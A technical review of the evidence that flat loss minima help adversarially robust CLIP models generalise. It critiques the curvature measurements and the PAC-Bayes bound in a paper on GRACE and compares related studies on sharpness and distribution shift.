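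A more important conflict is that the text calls GRACE's curvature comparable to WiSE-FT's, while the table gives a value about half as large. One of the two models has a robust accuracy of 25.44% and the other 0%, so if their curvature really were similar, the link between flatness and robustness would mostly disappear. "Comparable" may have meant only the same order of magnitude, but by that standard all four models are comparable and the table shows no difference worth explaining.

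The CVPR supplement and the conference slides by Chopra and colleagues resolve neither conflict. An earlier abstract claimed a gain of 13.5% in adversarial accuracy, which matches the difference between GRACE's average of 22.44 and the 8.95 of ordinary fine-tuning. The CVPR abstract gives 8.9% instead, without naming the model used for comparison. The first author's web page has no link to code, which would let others recompute the eigenvalues.

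### Which loss the eigenvalues describe

The supplement says the Hessian is of "the training loss", but the four models were not all trained with the same loss. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy on clean images, and TeCoA minimises it on attacked images. GRACE minimises clean cross-entropy plus two terms, each with its own multiplier. One is cross-entropy on attacked images after a harmful change to the weights. The other penalises differences between the features of clean images, attacked images and the perturbed model.

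If each eigenvalue refers to the model's own objective, GRACE's value depends on the objective's two multipliers, because the Hessian of a sum is the sum of the Hessians. The supplement's list of hyperparameters omits both. If clean cross-entropy and the attacked-image term had identical Hessians and the multiplier were 1, adding the attacked-image term would double the top eigenvalue, even though the model would be no more sensitive to weight changes on either kind of image. Measuring each model on its own objective would tend to make GRACE look sharper than it is, so it can't explain GRACE's low value.

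Alternatively, Chopra and colleagues may have used clean cross-entropy for every model. That would make the eigenvalues comparable across models, but TeCoA's weights would not be at a minimum of the measured loss, and the measurements would leave out the loss on attacked images. In the CIFAR-10 study by Stutz and colleagues, the average-case sharpness of the robust loss tracked robustness far better than that of the clean loss.

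Differences in confidence complicate the comparison whichever loss is used. Suppose the probability $p$ of the correct class is typically 0.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.6 after TeCoA. With two classes, the curvature contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. This factor alone would make TeCoA nearly three times as sharp, so its lower eigenvalue would have to come from logits that respond much less to changes in the weights. The features could be more stable, or the logits could just be on a smaller scale.

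The supplement does not give the scale of the logits. It defines them as plain products of image and text embeddings, without the factor by which CLIP multiplies the cosine similarities. If the embeddings had length 1 and there were no such factor, every logit would lie between −1 and 1. With 1,000 classes, the probability of the correct class could then never exceed 0.73%:

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+999\,e^{-1}}\approx 0.0073$$

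The experiments must therefore have used a scale factor or longer embeddings. If the scale factor differed between models after training, it would account for part of the difference in their eigenvalues. Measuring sharpness on normalised logits as well, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did, would show how large that part is.

### Curvature in LoRA coordinates

GRACE's eigenvalue is the hardest to interpret, because GRACE trains only LoRA factors, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the full weights. How training splits an update between the two factors can change the eigenvalue without changing any prediction. The size of the update also matters. The supplement writes a fine-tuned weight matrix as

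$$W = W^* + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $W^*$ is the pretrained matrix, $r$ the rank and $\alpha$ a constant. Replace the matrices with single numbers and write $c$ for $\alpha/r$, so that the weight changes by $u=cba$. Let $h$ be the curvature with respect to the full weight. At a minimum, the top eigenvalue with respect to $a$ and $b$ is $hc^2(a^2+b^2)$. If the two factors are equally large, this becomes

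$$\lambda_{\max} = 2hc\,|u|$$

With $h=c=1$, the eigenvalue is 2 for a model that has moved a distance of 1 from its pretrained weight and 0.2 for one that has moved 0.1, even though the loss has the same curvature in the full weight in both cases. A LoRA model can therefore look flat just because it stays near the pretrained weights, which is one of GRACE's aims. The eigenvalue is also proportional to $c$, which can't be calculated from the supplement because it gives the rank as 64 but not $\alpha$.

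Large differences in the top eigenvalue can accompany very small differences in performance outside the one-weight case too, as versions of LoRA show. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared several versions on language models and found that PiSSA had a much larger top eigenvalue than standard LoRA. The paper uses this to explain why PiSSA needs a lower learning rate. With well-chosen learning rates, the methods performed about equally well, and on one small model the best led the worst by only 0.43%.

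LoRA also leaves some directions out of the measurement. Restricting a Hessian to some of the weights can lower its top eigenvalue but cannot raise it, because the sharpest direction may involve the weights left out. A GRACE model could have a sharp direction in its frozen weights that the LoRA Hessian does not include.

The normalised Frobenius norm, the paper's other curvature measure, is biased in the opposite direction because it divides by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of trainable parameters. If LoRA with rank 64 acts on every weight matrix in the 12 blocks, $d$ is about 10.6 million, compared with 88 million for full fine-tuning of the image encoder. If both Hessians had the same few large eigenvalues and zeros elsewhere, the LoRA model's norm would be almost three times as large, so it would look sharper.

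A fairer test could add the product $BA$ to the pretrained matrix, which turns GRACE into an ordinary CLIP model with the same predictions. The Hessian with respect to its full weights would then be comparable with those of the other three models. Chopra and colleagues also trained LoRA versions of ordinary fine-tuning and TeCoA, and the Hessian eigenvalues of those versions would at least share GRACE's restriction to low-rank updates.

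### WiSE-FT and the models without a measurement

WiSE-FT's eigenvalue has a different problem, because an average of two sets of weights need not be a minimum of the training loss. ImageNet accuracy is 63.35% for the pretrained model, 70.20% for the average and 74.86% for the fine-tuned model, so the loss is probably still falling at the average, towards the fine-tuned weights.

The top eigenvalue does not measure this slope. If WiSE-FT's eigenvalue is 3,300 and the weights move by 0.001 in the direction of greatest curvature, the curvature adds about 0.0017 to the loss. A slope of 5 in the same direction would add 0.005, about three times as much. WiSE-FT may therefore be more sensitive to small weight changes than its eigenvalue suggests.

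The table has no eigenvalue for pretrained CLIP, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Ordinary fine-tuning may have sharpened the loss landscape while adversarial training did not change it, or the landscape may already have been sharp and adversarial training flattened it. If pretrained CLIP is as flat as GRACE, it would also be a counterexample to the link between flatness and robustness, since its robust accuracy is zero.

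FARE has a robust accuracy of 13.94% on ImageNet, roughly halfway between the ordinary pair of models and the robust pair. If its eigenvalue also fell near the middle, that would be better evidence of a graded relationship between robustness and curvature than anything in the table. All the models would need to be measured with the same loss, because FARE minimises a squared distance between embeddings rather than a cross-entropy.

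PMG-AFT is also missing, although it has the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet in the paper's comparison (26.80%). If flatness explained the ranking, PMG-AFT would have to be flatter than GRACE.

The most useful models to measure may be variants of GRACE that have the same objective and LoRA rank and differ only in the maximum rank of the weight perturbations. The supplement gives their accuracies but not their eigenvalues. Comparing the eigenvalues would avoid most of the problems above.

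### Where pretrained CLIP curves most

Chopra and colleagues measured the curvature of three pretrained CLIP models (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) block by block, using the Hessian trace per weight. Curvature differed by more than a factor of ten between blocks of the same model. For comparison, the largest top eigenvalue among the four fine-tuned models is 2.2 times the smallest.

In ViT-B/32, whose blocks are numbered 0 to 11, curvature is high in blocks 4 to 8 and peaks in block 8. The early and late blocks are much flatter. For the other two models, the supplement's text says only that curvature varies substantially with depth.

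According to another passage of the supplement, a small fraction of layers, "often the late transformer blocks", dominates the Hessian spectrum. Block 8, the ninth of twelve, might count as late, but that does not fit the description of the late blocks as flat. Both statements could be true if the last blocks had a few very large eigenvalues but a low average. The same passage cites the block-by-block analysis as evidence that the sharp layers are the most sensitive to shifted images. As described, that analysis only estimates the curvature of a batch loss and does not compare ordinary and shifted images.

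Positive and negative eigenvalues could also cancel in the profile. Ordinary fine-tuning raises pretrained CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by more than 11 points, so the pretrained weights are not at a minimum of the ImageNet loss, and some eigenvalues may be strongly negative. A block with large eigenvalues of both signs would then appear flat. The supplement does not specify which images made up the batch.

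The squared-gradient proxy that GRACE uses to set perturbation ranks during training is flawed, but it gives some independent support for the peak in the Hessian traces. Block 8 received weight perturbations of the highest rank, 4, while blocks 0 to 3 and block 11 stayed at rank zero throughout. Chopra and colleagues also say that the ranks follow changes in curvature during training. This claim is circular, because their block-by-block profile covers only the pretrained models and the only evidence they describe for those changes is the proxy that sets the ranks.

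The top eigenvalue of a whole network is at least as large as that of any one block, so a single sharp block can keep it high. Smoothing that block could halve the network's top eigenvalue without changing the other eleven blocks. GRACE concentrates its perturbations on the sharpest blocks, so a low top eigenvalue is close to what it was designed to achieve, but is weaker evidence that the network as a whole became flatter.

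### Other measurements from 2025 and 2026

There seem to be no other published curvature measurements of adversarially robust vision-language models from 2025 or 2026. Da Silva and colleagues measured 72 CLIP models, but these had been fine-tuned on ImageNet without adversarial training. The closest other work measures sharpness in vision-language models for different purposes.

*Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into actions. It hypothesises that a flatter model will follow instructions better when the fine-tuning data did not include that combination of image and instruction. To compare models with different losses, it divides worst-case sharpness by one plus the unperturbed loss and multiplies by 100. A 0.3 rise in loss therefore scores 15 if the loss starts at 1, but 10 if it starts at 2.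 Applied to the CLIP models, this measure would favour those with a high loss, so TeCoA might look flatter partly because it fits the data less well.

*Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses worst-case sharpness, but in prompt tuning. It studies calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Flatness around a prompt is weak evidence about the curvature of the image encoder's weights.

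*Double Visual Defense* describes ΔCLIP, which was adversarially trained on diverse data from pretraining onwards instead of being given a short adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. Its accuracy on clean images matches or exceeds that of ordinary CLIP models. Comparing its curvature with TeCoA's, on the same loss and with respect to the full weights, would help separate the effect of robustness from the damage that fine-tuning does.

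## Whether flatter CLIP models do better under distribution shift

Four models are too few to show whether flatness correlates with accuracy on shifted images. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 72 versions of CLIP ViT-B/32 and found that the flatter versions tended to do worse on most shifted test sets.

The 72 models are the pretrained CLIP model and 71 versions of it that a team led by Mitchell Wortsman fine-tuned on ImageNet for *Model soups* (2022), a paper on averaging models. The team drew each run's training settings at random, including the learning rate, number of epochs, augmentation, label smoothing and weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero). All 72 models have the same architecture, so they are points on one loss landscape, and architecture cannot explain differences in their sharpness. Da Silva and colleagues later tested geodesic sharpness on these models.

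Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness in 12 ways: worst-case and average-case, each with and without logit normalisation, at three radii. They used 2,048 ImageNet training images, and for the average case they drew 100 random weight changes per batch.

### Reading the correlations

Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ here compares sharpness with test error, not the generalisation gap. It is positive if the sharper model has the higher error in most of the 2,556 pairs of models. The flat-minimum argument predicts a positive $\tau$, and a negative one means flatter models tend to make more mistakes. The paper's introduction is a little confusing because it mentions a negative correlation with "OOD generalization", which would mean the opposite if generalisation meant accuracy rather than test error.

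| Test set | Worst case, radius 0.002, normalised logits | Worst case, radius 0.002, raw logits | Range over all 12 settings | Negative settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.21 to 0.20 | 5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | −0.10 | 0.08 | −0.32 to 0.21 | 8 |
| ImageNet-R | −0.39 | −0.51 | −0.62 to 0.26 | 11 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.34 to 0.09 | 11 |
| ObjectNet | −0.47 | −0.51 | −0.60 to 0.06 | 11 |
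| ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.58 | −0.67 to 0.23 | 11 |

Sharpness is almost no use for predicting which model does better on ImageNet. Results on ImageNet-V2 are similar, which is unsurprising because accuracy on it closely follows accuracy on ImageNet.

On ImageNet-A, which contains natural adversarial images, the correlation is negative in 11 of the 12 settings. A $\tau$ of −0.58 means that the flatter of two models has the higher error in 79% of pairs. At the most negative value, −0.67, this happens in about five pairs out of six. In the one remaining setting, $\tau$ is 0.23 and the flatter model has the lower error in about 62% of pairs. The pattern is much the same on ImageNet-R, which tests OOD accuracy, and the correlations are weaker on sketches.

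Chance cannot explain the larger values, because $\tau$ for 72 models would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 if sharpness and error were unrelated. The pretrained model does not drive the result either, since it appears in only 71 of the 2,556 pairs and could shift $\tau$ by at most 0.06. But the 12 settings reuse the same models and test errors, so 11 negative values out of 12 are much weaker evidence than 11 separate experiments would be.

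The average-case radii are uncertain. The paper's summary table lists 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 for CLIP, the same as for the worst case, but a figure caption gives 0.1. The average-case radii for the other ImageNet models range from 0.05 to 0.2, so the table's CLIP values may be a copying error. Both the most negative and the most positive correlation on ImageNet-A come from average-case settings. The six worst-case correlations are all negative, between −0.17 and −0.58.

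Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest models do well even if some sharp models do too. They found no support for either in the CLIP models.

### Learning rate as a common cause

The models with high error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A tended to be those fine-tuned at high learning rates, which also tended to produce flatter models. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that this explains the negative correlations. A low rate changes the pretrained features less, and those features work better on shifted images because CLIP learned them from far more varied data than ImageNet. The correlations therefore don't show that flatness itself harms CLIP.

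Some theory supports the first part of this explanation, that high learning rates give flat minima. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ can settle only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$, so a tenfold higher rate lowers that limit tenfold. This argument applies to ordinary curvature, while the evidence for adaptive sharpness is empirical. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness tended to be lower at higher learning rates, both in the CLIP models and in networks they trained on CIFAR-10.

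The second part fits the experiment by Wortsman and colleagues in which the learning rate mattered far more on shifted images than on ImageNet. Sharpness is also almost uncorrelated with ImageNet error, as one would expect if the learning rate mainly affected how much the model retained from pretraining.

A common cause like this can hide a real benefit of flatness. Suppose three models trained at a low learning rate have sharpness values of 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 50%, 51% and 52%. Three more, trained at a high learning rate, have sharpness values of 1, 2 and 3 and errors of 60%, 61% and 62%. At each learning rate, flatter models have lower error. But across all six models, $\tau$ between sharpness and error is −0.2, because the flatter model has the higher error in all nine pairs that mix the two rates, and these outnumber the six pairs that share a rate.

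Andriushchenko and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10, where they trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers with different learning rates, augmentations and strengths of SAM. Among ResNets with the same augmentation, sharper networks clearly had higher test error. But across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with normalised logits and −0.36 without. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those with the same augmentation.

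For CLIP, nobody seems to have made the corresponding comparison. Wortsman's team varied every setting at random, so the models do not fall into clear groups, and Andriushchenko and colleagues say they could not look for a finer trend. A first step would be to compare models within narrow bands of learning rate, although with 72 models there would be few in each band. For now, Andriushchenko and colleagues' results count against using sharpness to choose a CLIP model for shifted images, but they don't show how making a model flatter would affect it if everything else stayed fixed.

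Incomplete training could also contribute, because a model trained at a low learning rate may not have reached a minimum, and the remaining slope would raise its worst-case sharpness. This can't be the whole explanation, since the slope cancels out in average-case sharpness, and most of the correlations with that measure are also negative.

### Vision transformers trained without CLIP

The same study contains some evidence in favour of flatness, which its abstract does not mention. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 56 ViT-B/16 models that another team had trained on ImageNet from random weights. These models had no pretrained features to lose, so the explanation given for CLIP does not apply to them.

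Average-case sharpness, computed with normalised logits, correlated positively with test error for every test set and radius. The correlation was 0.42 to 0.46 on ImageNet, 0.38 or 0.39 on ImageNet-R, 0.42 or 0.43 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.29 to 0.31 on ImageNet-A. However, some flat models had high error on the shifted sets.

The correlation on ImageNet was −0.55 without normalisation at the smallest radius. Confidence may explain the reversal, since a model that has nearly memorised its training images can look flat and still have a high test error.

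The positive result did not hold for 54 similar models that had first been trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs. For these models, the same measure gave correlations between −0.25 and −0.06. When Andriushchenko and colleagues combined the two groups, the models with the extra pretraining were more accurate but had higher worst-case sharpness.

They use diagonal linear networks to show why the definition of sharpness matters so much. With a suitable scaling of the weight changes and simple data, average-case sharpness at a minimum equals the sum of the absolute coefficients $|\beta_i|$, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest $|\beta_i|$. Take two solutions:

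$$\beta = (1,0,0,0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta' = (0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$$

The first is flatter on average (1 compared with 2) and the second is flatter in the worst case (0.5 compared with 1). Which of them predicts new data better depends on whether the true coefficients are mostly zero. So which measure of flatness works depends on the data, and nobody knows in advance which one will work for a CLIP model on ImageNet.

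### Nine interpolated models

*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) studied flatness along the line between pretrained and fine-tuned weights, where the WiSE-FT average lies. The study used nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-A. For some models, weights at some point on the line gave higher accuracy than the pretrained weights. For others, every step away from the pretrained weights lowered accuracy, which the paper calls a failure mode.

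Overall sharpness did not distinguish the two kinds of model. Abdollahpoorrostam reports that flatter models consistently did worse on ImageNet-A and says this supports the result from the 72 models.

The support is weaker than it looks because the two studies measured sharpness differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured it on training images. Abdollahpoorrostam measured average-case adaptive sharpness on the ImageNet-A images themselves, with a radius of 1.0. At that radius, the typical random change to a weight is as large as the weight itself, and about 16% of the weights change sign.

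Changes that large could make any classifier useless. If they raise every model's loss to about 7, a model with an original loss of 2 has a sharpness of 5, and a model with an original loss of 3 has a sharpness of 4. The better model looks sharper because its loss had further to rise. The reported relation between flatness and poor accuracy may partly result from how sharpness is measured.

Abdollahpoorrostam then looked at single layers. One test moves a single layer along the line from its pretrained weights towards its fine-tuned weights, while every other layer keeps its pretrained weights. If this makes the loss on ImageNet-A unstable, the paper calls the layer a straggler. Layerwise sharpness is a separate measure of how much the loss rises when one layer of the fine-tuned model is perturbed and the whole model is then interpolated with pretrained CLIP.

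The paper's main claim is that the layerwise sharpness of stragglers does predict accuracy on ImageNet-A. On this account, a fine-tuned model fails if at least one layer is very flat, with a sharpness close to zero. The flat-minimum argument would suggest the reverse.

The evidence for this is four models, two that failed and two that succeeded. All four had a layer with near-zero sharpness, which in the successful models appeared at the point on the line where their accuracy was highest. Abdollahpoorrostam interprets the layer in the successful models as the reason their accuracy declines beyond that point. The presence of such a layer therefore cannot distinguish the models that succeeded from those that failed, though where it appears on the line might.

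For the failing models, the best point is the pretrained end of the line. The fine-tuned weights have no influence there, so perturbing them doesn't change the loss, and every layer's sharpness is zero. If the paper measured sharpness at that point, the near-zero values are meaningless. Elsewhere on the line, an average near zero could also result from large rises and falls in loss that cancel, because the weights there are not at a minimum of the loss on ImageNet-A.

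The pruning test is more interesting. In each layer with near-zero sharpness, the algorithm sets a random half of the fine-tuned weights to zero and then interpolates with pretrained CLIP as before. This prevented the collapse in accuracy in two failing models. However, the paper doesn't describe a control that prunes other layers in the same way. Pruning might help simply because it removes some of fine-tuning's changes to the model. If so, restoring the layer's pretrained weights should work at least as well.

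Nine models are enough to show that a rule has exceptions, but they are weak evidence for a new rule. If there were no true relation, Kendall's $\tau$ across nine models would have a standard deviation of about 0.27, so even a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance. The paper reports no correlation coefficient. Its layerwise claim rests on even fewer models, and all the evidence comes from one test set.

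### The case for flatness

The strongest experimental evidence that flatness helps under distribution shift comes from domain generalisation, where a model trains on several kinds of image, called domains, and is tested on a new kind. The PACS dataset, for example, has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes, and each domain serves in turn as the unseen one.

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the weights from a single training run to reach a flatter minimum. Earlier averaging methods copied the weights every few epochs. SWAD copies them at every iteration, starting when the validation loss stops improving and ending when it has clearly begun to rise. The result is one network, which takes no more compute to run than a network trained without averaging.

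The experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and five collections of images. Mean accuracy on unseen domains rose from 63.3% with ordinary training to 66.9% with SWAD, but the 63.3% baseline came from earlier work. When Cha and colleagues reran ordinary training with three times as many iterations on the largest collection, mean accuracy reached 64.2%, so about 2.7 points is a fairer estimate of the gain.

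They also measured flatness directly on PACS, by averaging the rise in loss over 100 random weight changes of a given length. SWAD found the flattest minimum in every comparison, on both the training domains and the unseen domain.

A sceptic could reply that SWAD merely trains a better classifier. Cha and colleagues answer this with methods that improve ordinary accuracy without aiming at flatness. One of them, CutMix, trains on images that combine patches from two photographs:

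| Training on PACS | Accuracy, training domains | Accuracy, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 97.6% | 83.8% |
| SAM | 97.4% | 85.5% |
| SWAD | 97.7% | 87.1% |

CutMix and SWAD are almost equally accurate on the training domains, but SWAD scores more than three points higher on the unseen one. Better accuracy on the training domains therefore cannot explain SWAD's advantage.

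Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with SWAD also raised its accuracy, from 76.5% to 77.0% on ImageNet and from 36.7% to 38.8% on ImageNet-R. This result is the most relevant to CLIP, though the network did not start from CLIP's weights.

### What weight averaging changes besides flatness

SAM's results fit poorly with the idea that flatter minima do better under distribution shift. SAM searches for flat minima directly, but its 0.2-point gain on the unseen domain in PACS was not statistically significant. Adding SAM to SWAD lowered mean accuracy across five datasets from 66.9% to 65.5%.

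Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, followed this up on OfficeHome, which has images of everyday objects in four styles. They trained on three styles, tested on the fourth (art), and measured flatness with the Hessian trace. SAM's minima were about as flat as those from weight averaging, or flatter, but its accuracy on art was lower. Combining the two methods gave flatter minima than either alone but didn't improve accuracy over averaging.

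Their explanation is that averaging weights works like averaging predictions. When the weights are close together, a network with averaged weights gives nearly the same output as the average of the separate networks' outputs. For squared error, the expected error of an average of $M$ networks is then approximately

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

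The bias is the error of the prediction averaged over all possible training runs. The variance is how much single runs scatter around that average, and the covariance is how much the errors of two runs vary together. With a variance of 4, a covariance of 1 and 20 networks, the variance and covariance terms add up to 1.15, compared with 4 for a single network. If the covariance were 3, they would add up to 3.05.

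Ramé and colleagues argue that variance grows when the test images look unlike the training images, because training then constrains the predictions less. Averaging would help most in that case. It would not help if the shift changed which label goes with an image, since averaging does not change the bias.

This also explains why SAM and averaging combine badly. Ramé and colleagues found that the predictions of weight copies from a SAM run differ less than those from an ordinary run, so averaging the copies removes less error. Cha and colleagues had suspected the same thing.

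The two groups disagree on how flat SAM's minima are. Cha and colleagues found SWAD's minima flatter than SAM's on PACS, whereas Ramé and colleagues found SAM's about as flat as those of a different averaging method on OfficeHome. They used different measures, neither of them adaptive. Adding SAM to averaging flattened the minimum further but brought no benefit, which seems to be the result hardest to reconcile with a flatness explanation.

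Weight averaging may also reduce weight drift. The average of several sets of weights is never farther from the pretrained weights than those sets are on average, and it is usually closer. SWAD may therefore preserve more of the pretrained features while flattening the minimum. But in the CLIP pool, the flat models tended to be those trained with high learning rates, which preserve fewer of these features. If weight drift were what mattered, flatness would go with good OOD accuracy for SWAD and poor OOD accuracy in the CLIP pool, as the experiments found.

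### Sharpness-aware training

SAM has done better in other experiments. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Schapiro and Zhao (2024) compared eight SAM variants on domains the models had not trained on. The original SAM beat Adam by 4.76% on average, and the strongest variants beat Adam by 8.01%.

These gains are much larger than the 1.2 points that Cha and colleagues reported for SAM across their five collections. They show that training for flatness can improve OOD accuracy, but not whether flatness causes the improvement. Schapiro and Zhao cite earlier work in which low sharpness did not account for all of SAM's benefits.

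*When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets* supplies the best-known evidence on transformers.

*When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) used SAM to train transformers on ImageNet from random weights. A ViT-B/16 reached 79.9% on ImageNet and 26.4% on ImageNet-R, compared with 79.3% and 25.7% for a ResNet-152. On ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions, the ViT reached 56.6% and the ResNet 52.2%.

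These numbers come from two different architectures, so they do not isolate the effect of SAM. The lead on ImageNet-R is about the same as on ImageNet, which suggests little or no extra robustness to renditions. The lead on corrupted photographs is more convincing evidence of extra robustness.

More recent work is divided. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* argues that augmentation improves accuracy under distribution shift by leading to flatter minima. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) considers it plausible that flat minima generalise poorly when training data are scarce. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) lists findings on both sides and calls the relationship unclear, which still seems right.

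### Models without adversarial training

None of this evidence concerns adversarially robust CLIP models. The 72 models came from a random search over ordinary training settings, and neither Andriushchenko and colleagues nor Abdollahpoorrostam describes adversarial training or reports robust accuracy.

The models in both studies probably have almost no robust accuracy. Chopra and colleagues attacked pretrained CLIP ViT-B/16 and four versions, including WiSE-FT, that were fine-tuned on ImageNet without adversarial images. All five had 0.00% robust accuracy on ImageNet. ViT-B/32 does no better after ordinary fine-tuning.

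The correlations therefore can't be carried over to robust models. Much of the variation in flatness in the CLIP pool seems to come from the learning rate. In TeCoA or GRACE, it may come mainly from adversarial training, which could affect the pretrained features quite differently. In the four-model comparison, TeCoA and GRACE are both flat, but TeCoA has poor accuracy on shifted images and GRACE has good accuracy.

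The two studies also measured sharpness only on unmodified images, so they don't show whether a flat robust loss is associated with OOD accuracy. Testing this would require a set of CLIP models adversarially fine-tuned with different learning rates and attack strengths, with sharpness measured on both clean and attacked images. Recording how far each model's weights moved from pretrained CLIP would also allow flat and sharp models to be compared at equal distances.

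## The theoretical argument from flatness to generalisation under shift

Some measured correlations between flatness and accuracy on shifted images are positive and others negative, so a proof that flat minima generalise under shift would be valuable. Chopra and colleagues offer one, using PAC-Bayes theory, which Wu and colleagues also used to justify AWP. They derive an upper bound on a fine-tuned model's loss in its worst domain, which includes the Hessian trace as a term.

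### A prior, a posterior and a price for distance

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random. The prior $P$ is a probability distribution over weights that must not depend on the training data, and the posterior $Q$ is the distribution after training. The bound becomes looser as the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ increases. This divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as training moves them apart. The bound includes it because some weight settings fit the training images by luck, and training has little room to select them if the posterior stays close to the prior.

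Let $R$ be the expected loss on new images from the same source and $\hat R$ the average loss on $n$ training images. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim Q}[R(\theta')]\le \mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim Q}[\hat R(\theta')]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/q)}{2n}}$$

For fine-tuning, a natural prior is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ around the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. The posterior is a Gaussian of the same width around the fine-tuned weights $\theta$. The divergence is then

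$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is the squared weight drift in units of the noise. With 10,000 images and $q=0.05$, a drift of $2\sigma$ adds 0.023 to the bound and a drift of $100\sigma$ adds 0.50.

### From noisy weights to the Hessian trace

The first term on the right of the bound is the average training loss of the noisy networks. It equals the training loss at $\theta$ plus the average-case sharpness, so the same second-order expansion as before gives

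$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R(\theta+\nu)]\approx\hat R(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(\hat H)$$

Here $\nu$ is the noise in the weights, and the hats mark quantities computed on the training images.

Raising the noise level $\sigma$ shrinks the bound's drift term but increases its curvature term. A network at a flat minimum can tolerate more noise, so it can move farther from the pretrained weights without increasing the bound. This argument for flatness is sound as far as the second-order approximation holds, but it applies to networks with noisy weights, and only to new images from the same source as the training images.

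### The bound for robust fine-tuning

Chopra and colleagues want a bound for a single network and for several kinds of image. They define the robust risk $R_{\text{rob}}$ as the highest of three expected losses: on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on shifted images and on attacked images. Their theorem states that

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)\le\hat R_{\text{ID}}(\theta)+\underbrace{\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}+\frac{\ln(2n/q)}{2n}}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)\big)}_{\text{sharpness}}+\underbrace{\max_{s,t}d(\mathcal D_s,\mathcal D_t)+\lambda^*}_{\text{discrepancy}}$$

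where $\hat R_{\text{ID}}$ is the training loss on ImageNet. The divergence $d$ compares how often two classifiers disagree in domain $s$ and in domain $t$. It is twice the largest difference that any pair of classifiers in the permitted class can produce, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the lowest combined error that one classifier in the class can reach on the domains.

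They describe low drift, low sharpness and low discrepancy as necessary for robust fine-tuning, and predict a different failure when each is missing. High drift should damage zero-shot accuracy, sharp minima should leave the model open to attack, and unstable features should lower accuracy on shifted images.

An upper bound cannot support these predictions. The actual loss may be low even when the bound is high, so the conditions are at most sufficient for low loss. The bound also adds its three terms into a single total, which does not link curvature to attacks or link drift to zero-shot accuracy.

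### Where the proof fails

PAC-Bayes bounds the expected loss of the noisy networks. To get back to the single network $\theta$, one has to expand the left side of the inequality as well, and that produces a second trace:

$$R(\theta)\lesssim\hat R(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\big[\mathrm{tr}(\hat H)-\mathrm{tr}(H)\big]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/q)}{2n}}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the expected loss on new images, and its trace has a minus sign in the derivation. The printed theorem includes only this trace, with a plus sign. If $\mathrm{tr}(\hat H)$ is 100,000 and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is 120,000, the curvature term is $-10{,}000\,\sigma^2$ in the derivation but $+60{,}000\,\sigma^2$ in the theorem.

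The printed term may still be a valid upper bound, because it exceeds the correct term whenever $\mathrm{tr}(\hat H)$ is less than twice $\mathrm{tr}(H)$. But the bound is then loose, and reducing the excess does not make a model generalise better. If the two traces are equal, the second-order formula does not depend on curvature.

A known repair is to assume, as Pierre Foret and colleagues did when they introduced SAM, that random noise in the weights does not lower the expected loss. Then $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is not negative (to second order), so one can drop it and keep $\mathrm{tr}(\hat H)$. This gives a penalty on sharpness, but only the sharpness of the ordinary training loss.

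The extension to three domains has a different gap. The proof applies PAC-Bayes to each domain, which requires training images from each, but Chopra and colleagues do not train on shifted images. The proof also replaces the highest of the three losses with their sum, yet its final line contains only the ImageNet training loss. The discrepancy term could extend the bound from ImageNet to the other domains, but then PAC-Bayes would be needed only for ImageNet, and the Hessian of the robust risk would never appear.

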